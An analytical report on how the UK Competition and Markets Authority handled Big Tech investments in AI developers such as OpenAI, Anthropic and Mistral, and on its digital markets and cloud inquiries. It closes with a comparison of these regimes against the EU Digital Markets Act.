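A coalition that included Foxglove, Article 19, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Open Markets Institute had asked for much more. Its January 2024 submission, published by Article 19 as *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024), argued that Microsoft's investment gave it significant influence over OpenAI. In Open Markets Institute's *Civil Society Groups Urge UK to Investigate Microsoft's Monopolistic Partnership with OpenAI*, Max von Thun compared the deal to earlier investments that technology giants had used to eliminate potential rivals. But the think tank ITIF had argued in *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership* (2023) that the partnership was not a relevant merger situation. The CMA eventually agreed that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI, but found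 that the partnership was not a relevant merger situation and so fell outside its jurisdiction.

The coalition's second submission, Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), concerned Mistral, Inflection and Anthropic. The coalition asked the CMA to open full Phase 1 investigations, consider the deals' combined effect on the industry, and unwind any that proved anti-competitive. It also asked the CMA to examine them under the separate law against anti-competitive agreements, which applies even without a change of control. It proposed forced licensing, guaranteed access to infrastructure on fair terms and, if necessary, a ban on dominant companies entering parts of the AI market. Its model was the 1956 settlement that kept the American telephone monopoly AT&T out of computing and opened its patents to competitors. Shrishak (2024), in *The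 UK Competition Authority Should Investigate the AI Partnerships now*, warned that delay could lead to a repeat of the concentration already seen in search, browsers and cloud computing.

The CMA's inquiries did not support some of the coalition's factual claims. The coalition suspected that Microsoft had pushed Mistral away from open-source models, because Mistral launched a closed one on the day of the deal, but the CMA found no way Microsoft could have done so. The coalition also called Inflection a possible "killer acquisition", but the CMA found that Inflection's chatbot was struggling and that rivals hardly noticed it. The coalition had a stronger case on Amazon, because the CMA never settled the question of Amazon's influence over Anthropic. The CMA also did not answer the request to look at the deals together, because merger control tests each deal separately.

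After the OpenAI decision, Foxglove called the CMA "defanged". Its co-executive director, Rosa Curling, told the BBC that the CMA had waited more than a year and then, weeks after a former Amazon executive became its chair, decided that "everything was absolutely fine all along". The CMA had expressly declined to make that finding. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* pointed out that the CMA had also turned down other AI partnership cases in 2024, under the previous chair. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said that nobody should read the result as a "clean bill of health" and that the CMA had to stay within the powers Parliament gave it.

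The delay needs more explaining. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, so the preceding 15 months of work were not subject to the statutory deadline for Phase 1. Macfarlanes questioned why a case mainly about jurisdiction took so long. Bamford blamed the changing relationship between the companies and, as Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI* reported, contrasted the case with the quicker reviews of the other AI partnerships. The explanation is credible, but the wait helped Microsoft, which was able to cite the looser computing terms in a submission dated 13 January, eight days before it announced them.

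The European Commission had reached a similar view much sooner. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. This makes it less likely that British politics decided the outcome, since UK ministers had no authority over the Commission. The Commission's view is little help in judging whether the CMA should have acted earlier, because EU merger law applies only when one company gains decisive influence over another and has no equivalent of the UK's lower threshold.

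### Has concentration gone unchecked?

Competition among AI model developers has grown since the reviews began. In the CMA's web data for the UK, ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell from 60–70% in January 2024 to 50–60% in April, while Claude's rose. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that anyone could download and run, and charged far less for access than OpenAI did for a comparable model. OpenAI also released downloadable models that August. Google and Anthropic now compete closely with OpenAI to make the most capable model, so the lead that worried the CMA in 2023 has largely gone.

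By contrast, the CMA provisionally found in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had strong positions in supplying the specialised computing power those models need. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main challengers, depends on Amazon and Google for investment and computing. Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, has invested in OpenAI and Mistral. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run marketplaces where developers sell their models, and Microsoft can build AI features into Windows and its office software.

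Later deals have added to these connections while making them less exclusive. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Within days OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. Two weeks after that, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

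A developer with several powerful backers is harder for any one of them to control, which works in a deal's favour under the CMA's test. But the developer may still have no source of computing power other than its backers. Merger control deals reasonably well with the risk of control by one backer, but it hardly addresses this dependence. The campaigners were therefore wrong to expect the partnerships to stifle competition between models so soon, but they had good reason to worry about who supplies the infrastructure.

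### What a review could have changed

If the CMA had established jurisdiction over the OpenAI partnership and found harm, it could even have ordered Microsoft to sell its stake. A narrower remedy would have suited its concerns better. It would have ended Microsoft's exclusive supply of computing power to OpenAI and guaranteed rival cloud providers and software companies access to OpenAI's models. The companies later largely ended the exclusivity themselves, but there is no public evidence that the investigation caused this. OpenAI's need for computing power is enough to explain it, although Microsoft had an obvious interest in showing the CMA a looser relationship.

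A British remedy might therefore have given Microsoft's competitors earlier access to OpenAI's models. This could have mattered most in 2023, when businesses were choosing their first AI suppliers and OpenAI had a clear lead. The remedy would not have produced more chips or a fourth large cloud provider. A prohibition could also have cost OpenAI money it needed to compete. The CMA recognised this risk when it wrote that partnerships help developers obtain scarce inputs and reach customers faster.

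Even if the CMA had found harm in the Inflection case, the harm would have been difficult to remedy. The CMA could have restricted Microsoft's use of the licence, but it could not have made employees who had chosen to leave Inflection return.

### Would the new tests catch these deals?

The law has already changed in a way that could help the CMA. Since January 2025, a size test based on a 33% share of supply can be met even if the two businesses do not compete. Amazon could plausibly reach that share in at least one of its businesses, and Anthropic has British customers. If the same partnership came up today, it might well meet this test, and the CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

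The government's planned reforms could make these partnerships harder to review. Its proposed threshold of perhaps 15% for material influence would not catch them by itself, because Amazon and Google took non-voting interests in Anthropic and Microsoft's potential stake in Mistral was below 1%. Whether the CMA could review them would depend on the other factors in the closed list. The approach it set out in the Mistral case will survive if the list includes a developer's dependence on a supplier of computing power. Otherwise, companies could avoid review by gaining influence through supply contracts. A rule that made the CMA measure shares by sales alone would also undo the Inflection precedent.

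These changes await the Competition Reform Bill. Meanwhile, the CMA has tried to clarify the existing tests through guidance, which Bamford said would draw on the AI cases. Neither the guidance nor the new size test removes the time limit that prevented the CMA from acting on OpenAI. The same limit may also have prevented it from acting on Anthropic. If Amazon did acquire material influence in 2023 or 2024, the CMA would now need to show that this influence had increased to de facto control.

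## The digital markets powers in use, compared with the EU Digital Markets Act

Between January 2025 and early December 2026, the CMA used the strategic market status (SMS) regime to designate two firms, Google and Apple, and to impose three conduct requirements, all on Google's search business. Elsewhere it has relied on voluntary commitments or is still consulting.

### Search and mobile platforms

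The CMA designated Google for search in October 2025, and Google and Apple for their mobile platforms later that month. The search designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer queries with generated text. It does not cover Google's Gemini assistant, which the CMA promised to keep under review.

The first conduct requirement, of 3 June 2026, lets publishers keep their content out of the AI features in Google's search results. When proposing the rule, the CMA (2026) called it a world first. Two more requirements followed on 17 June, one on fair ranking and one on data portability, which lets users take their data to other services.

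A fourth measure, still a proposal, would require Google to offer people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and to prompt them again every year. In September the CMA revised the plan so that AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear on the choice screen if they met technical and security criteria. Any service on the screen would have to credit publishers' content. The revision shows the regime adapting quickly to a new kind of competitor, but it required a second consultation, and the CMA now expects to decide by the end of 2026. The revision also makes the exclusion of Gemini harder to defend, because the CMA justified the change by saying that people increasingly use assistants as their search service.

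The CMA has required less of Apple. In April 2026 it accepted commitments from Apple and Google instead of imposing conduct requirements. According to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, these should give developers more certainty about app distribution and let them request access to iPhone functions. In June the CMA began consulting on "steering" rules, which would let app developers direct customers to other ways to pay. It also wants the two companies to justify any fees they charge for this, according to Euronews' *UK watchdog moves to break Apple and Google's grip on app payments* (2026). In October it proposed opening up the iPhone's NFC chip, which makes contactless payments. More than a year after Apple's designation, none of these proposals binds the company.

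### The cloud inquiry

Cloud computing is the best test of the CMA's preference for negotiation, because a full inquiry had already found a problem. The communications regulator Ofcom referred the market to the CMA in October 2023. An independent inquiry group, chaired by Kip Meek, reported on 31 July 2025 that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft had significant market power. Each received up to 40% of British customers' cloud spending, and Google was a distant third.

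The group identified three obstacles to competition. Providers charged "egress fees" to move data out of their clouds, and technical differences made it hard to switch providers or use several clouds together. Microsoft also charged AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers of its own cloud, Azure. A company that relied on that software therefore paid more to run it on a rival's cloud.

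The group could have imposed remedies itself, but it instead recommended that the CMA's board prioritise SMS investigations into both firms, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, predicted in *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition* that the board would not decide until early 2026 and that meaningful intervention would take another 12 to 18 months.

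Meek resigned about a month before the board announced its decision, complaining of the "glacial" pace of reform and expressing concern about the CMA's independence. On 31 March 2026 the board, with Doug Gurr recused, declined to open either cloud investigation. It accepted voluntary changes from both companies and announced an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software.

The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out what the companies offered:

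- Customers who switch provider can move their data out free of charge for 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. This applies even if they move only one service.
- Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost to transfer data between them.
- UK contracts include these terms, so customers can enforce them.
- The companies connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
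- Customers and competitors can formally request better links between services.

Some of this came from EU regulation. Microsoft had already capped the cost of transfers between clouds in September 2025 to comply with the EU Data Act, which regulates switching between cloud providers, and applied the cap in the UK too. Both companies also agreed to bring future EU technical standards to the UK. The CMA can take more credit for the longer switching periods and the contractual rights.

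The offers did not cover Microsoft's software prices. The board acknowledged that it had seen no material progress on prices, which was one reason it chose to investigate business software. So negotiation worked best on changes that EU law was already pushing the companies to make, and failed where Microsoft would have had to give up an advantage over its rivals.

### Was the voluntary route a retreat?

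Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, in *How the UK Retreated on Cloud* (2026), called Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud commitments "deferrals dressed up as progress" and objected that Amazon faced no binding requirements. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, said in IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the strategic market status (SMS) framework would have no real impact. The Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google, was less dismissive but wanted swift action if the companies broke their promises.

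Some smaller providers also told the CMA that public contracts were not fairly put out to tender and that the largest companies had privileged access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. Cheaper data transfers do not address these complaints. The CMA has promised to advise the government on procurement, but ministers and public bodies decide what to buy.

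The board defended its decision on grounds of speed, arguing that a business software investigation could deal with the most serious problems while talks continued on the rest, and that it could still open a cloud investigation later. The law firm Steptoe also saw benefits in the CMA's move from "ball-breaker to deal-maker", but its *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* called the cloud settlement exceptional. Neither company in that settlement had been designated for the activity in question, unlike Apple and Google in the app store talks. The CMA therefore had less leverage over them, since it would have to complete an investigation before imposing a rule.

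Radsch underestimated the Microsoft investigation. It can address the software prices that distort competition in cloud computing, and its provisional decision came in under seven months, not the nine that Radsch expected. But even if the CMA designates Microsoft on time, the designation will come more than 18 months after the inquiry's finding, and the CMA will still need to write a rule on pricing. The Balanced Economy Project's forecast looks about right for software pricing, though too gloomy about egress fees.

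The CMA's first progress review, on 16 October 2026, found that AWS and Microsoft had carried out much of what they promised. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* that both had dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted customers to be able to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them more easily. In November it asked developers for evidence on both issues, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) page. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation. The harder test is whether more customers switch or use several clouds, which may not happen even if the companies keep their promises.

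Critics also say the inquiry neglected AI computing. None of its three areas for action concerned the supply of the specialised chips that developers need to train and run large models. Cheaper transfers would help a business use an AI model on one cloud with data stored on another, but would not give a developer another source of scarce computing power. The European Commission put more weight on AI, saying in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra demand AI created.

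### Microsoft's business software

The CMA opened its investigation on 14 May 2026 and proposed on 16 October to designate Microsoft. The proposal covers Windows on personal computers, productivity software such as Word and Excel, security software, server operating systems and databases. The CMA argues that Microsoft's commercial practices and the way its products work together make it hard for customers to leave and for other developers to compete.

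If the CMA designates Microsoft, it will first examine the prices that rival cloud providers pay for Microsoft's software. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported that the CMA also plans to examine bundling and whether other AI providers can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A rival assistant may need access to a company's emails, documents and calendars to be useful at work, and many of these are stored in Microsoft's products. The CMA raised a similar concern about office software in 2024.

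Microsoft disagrees with the CMA and says that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. It has adopted common standards that let AI agents connect to Azure services, which is some evidence for this claim. But a rival that can connect to Microsoft's products could still lose customers because Microsoft bundles Copilot with software they already need, so the CMA must also examine prices and contracts. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page, updated with consultation responses on 2 December, gives a statutory deadline of 13 February 2027.

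### The companies' objections

Google, Apple, Microsoft and AWS all think the regime goes too far. When the CMA designated Google's and Apple's mobile platforms, Google called the decision disproportionate and Apple warned that EU-style rules would weaken privacy and security and delay new features. IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’* reports that Microsoft and AWS both criticised the cloud report. Microsoft argued that fast growth and heavy investment in AI had made the cloud market more competitive than ever. The trade body CCIA's warning about confirmation bias in merger decisions also applies to the SMS regime, because it has no independent panel.

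The argument about growth is weaker than it sounds, because a market can grow quickly while its customers stay locked in, and investment by the largest providers does not make it cheaper to leave them. The security concern is stronger, because opening a payment chip or an operating system to outside developers creates new points of attack, which the company that built it usually understands best. This is a reason to design each rule carefully, as the British regime allows. Firms can also claim the regime's countervailing benefits exemption.

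### How the Digital Markets Act differs

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies the same list of about 20 obligations to all "gatekeepers". These include bans on favouring their own products in rankings and on stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper offers. The European Commission normally designates gatekeepers by size. The main thresholds are annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, plus a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a smaller service after an investigation. Gatekeepers have six months after designation to comply.

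The Commission does not have to prove that a practice harms competition before the ban applies. Gatekeepers also cannot escape an obligation by showing that their conduct benefits users overall, a defence available in the UK. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, as in the UK, or 20% for repeated breaches.

The Digital Markets Act's fixed list of obligations saves time on familiar problems but can miss new ones. It has no direct equivalent of the British rule that lets publishers opt out of Google's AI features, and the Commission opened an ordinary antitrust case on that subject in December 2025. The list is also poorly suited to cloud services, because it was written mainly for consumer platforms.

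The two regimes can be compared on four kinds of conduct. The CMA cannot yet fine a company over any of them, because it has only proposals and voluntary commitments.

| Conduct | UK position | EU position | EU fines | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App payments | Steering rules proposed in June 2026 | Binding since March 2024 | Apple, €500 million in April 2025 | EU: few price cuts in a study Apple funded |
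| Choice screens | Revised proposal in September 2026; decision expected by year end | Binding since March 2024 | None for Apple; browser case closed in April 2025 | EU: some small browsers gained users |
| Access for AI assistants | Voluntary process for requesting access to iPhone functions | General access duty since March 2024; proceedings on Android and Gemini opened in January 2026 | Those proceedings set out duties and carry no fine | No reliable figures yet |
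| Cloud | Voluntary changes since March 2026 | AWS and Azure designated in December 2026 | None possible until obligations apply in June 2027 | UK: exit fees dropped; effect on switching unknown |

Evidence of the Digital Markets Act's effects is limited even in the EU. The browser maker Aloha said its EU users rose by 250% in March 2024, the month choice screens appeared, but it had few users to begin with. A 2025 study by the economics consultancy Analysis Group, paid for by Apple, found that developers rarely cut prices after Apple reduced their commissions. Lower commissions might still help developers invest or survive.

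In the proceedings on AI assistants, the Commission set out to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. The CMA has no comparable binding rule. Its choice screen would help people find a rival assistant but would not give that assistant more access to the phone's features.

The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026, less than 13 months later, although neither met the size thresholds. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services* reports that AWS will appeal and that Microsoft accused the Commission of ignoring Google's growing power. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* had welcomed the preliminary decision in June as a major step.

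The designation may be less useful than its supporters hope. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* notes that the Commission is still investigating whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud services. If they do not, the EU's binding rules will miss part of the problem. The UK has more relevant promises, but it cannot enforce them.

### Delayed products, slow remedies and American pressure

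The claim that the DMA delays products in Europe is partly true. Apple withheld iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, from EU users and blamed the law. Apple's AI features reached EU iPhones in April 2025, months after they reached British ones. Google introduced AI Overviews in Britain in August 2024 and in the first EU countries in March 2025.

The DMA was probably not the only cause of the delays. Google launched AI Overviews in Switzerland, where the DMA does not apply, at the same time as in Germany. Companies also choose how to respond to a rule, and Apple has an interest in blaming the DMA, since it used the Commission's review in September 2025 to call for the law's repeal. There is little evidence yet on whether Britain's bespoke rules avoid such delays, because the CMA has imposed so few.

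The claim that British flexibility delays remedies is stronger, although the initial gap is smaller than critics suggest. The CMA imposed its first conduct requirement 17 months after its powers took effect, and the DMA's obligations began to bind the first gatekeepers 16 months after that law came into force. But the DMA's obligations covered six companies and 22 services at once, whereas the CMA's first requirement covered one issue at one company. EU rules can also take time to change behaviour. The Commission fined Apple over app payments 13 months after the obligations began to apply.

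The way the CMA chooses cases adds to the delay. It considers whether it has enough staff, how its cases are balanced across companies, and whether action abroad might solve the problem. These considerations are sensible, but they let the CMA postpone a rule even after it has found harm, as it did with Microsoft's software prices.

It is harder to show that American trade pressure has softened either regime. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies. The Commission opened its cloud investigations less than three months later and went on to designate both firms. Its €500 million fine on Apple was far below the legal maximum, which could reflect caution about trade, but the Commission must also keep fines proportionate.

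In Britain, the suspicion of American pressure rests mainly on timing. The board's published reasons for its cloud decision include the government's growth steer, which was already pushing it to cooperate with large companies, so the decision can be explained without American pressure. Radsch mentioned that pressure as a reason to reduce Britain's dependence on American cloud providers, not as the cause of the CMA's decision. The CMA's proposal to designate Microsoft seven months later also counts against the idea that it has stopped confronting American firms.
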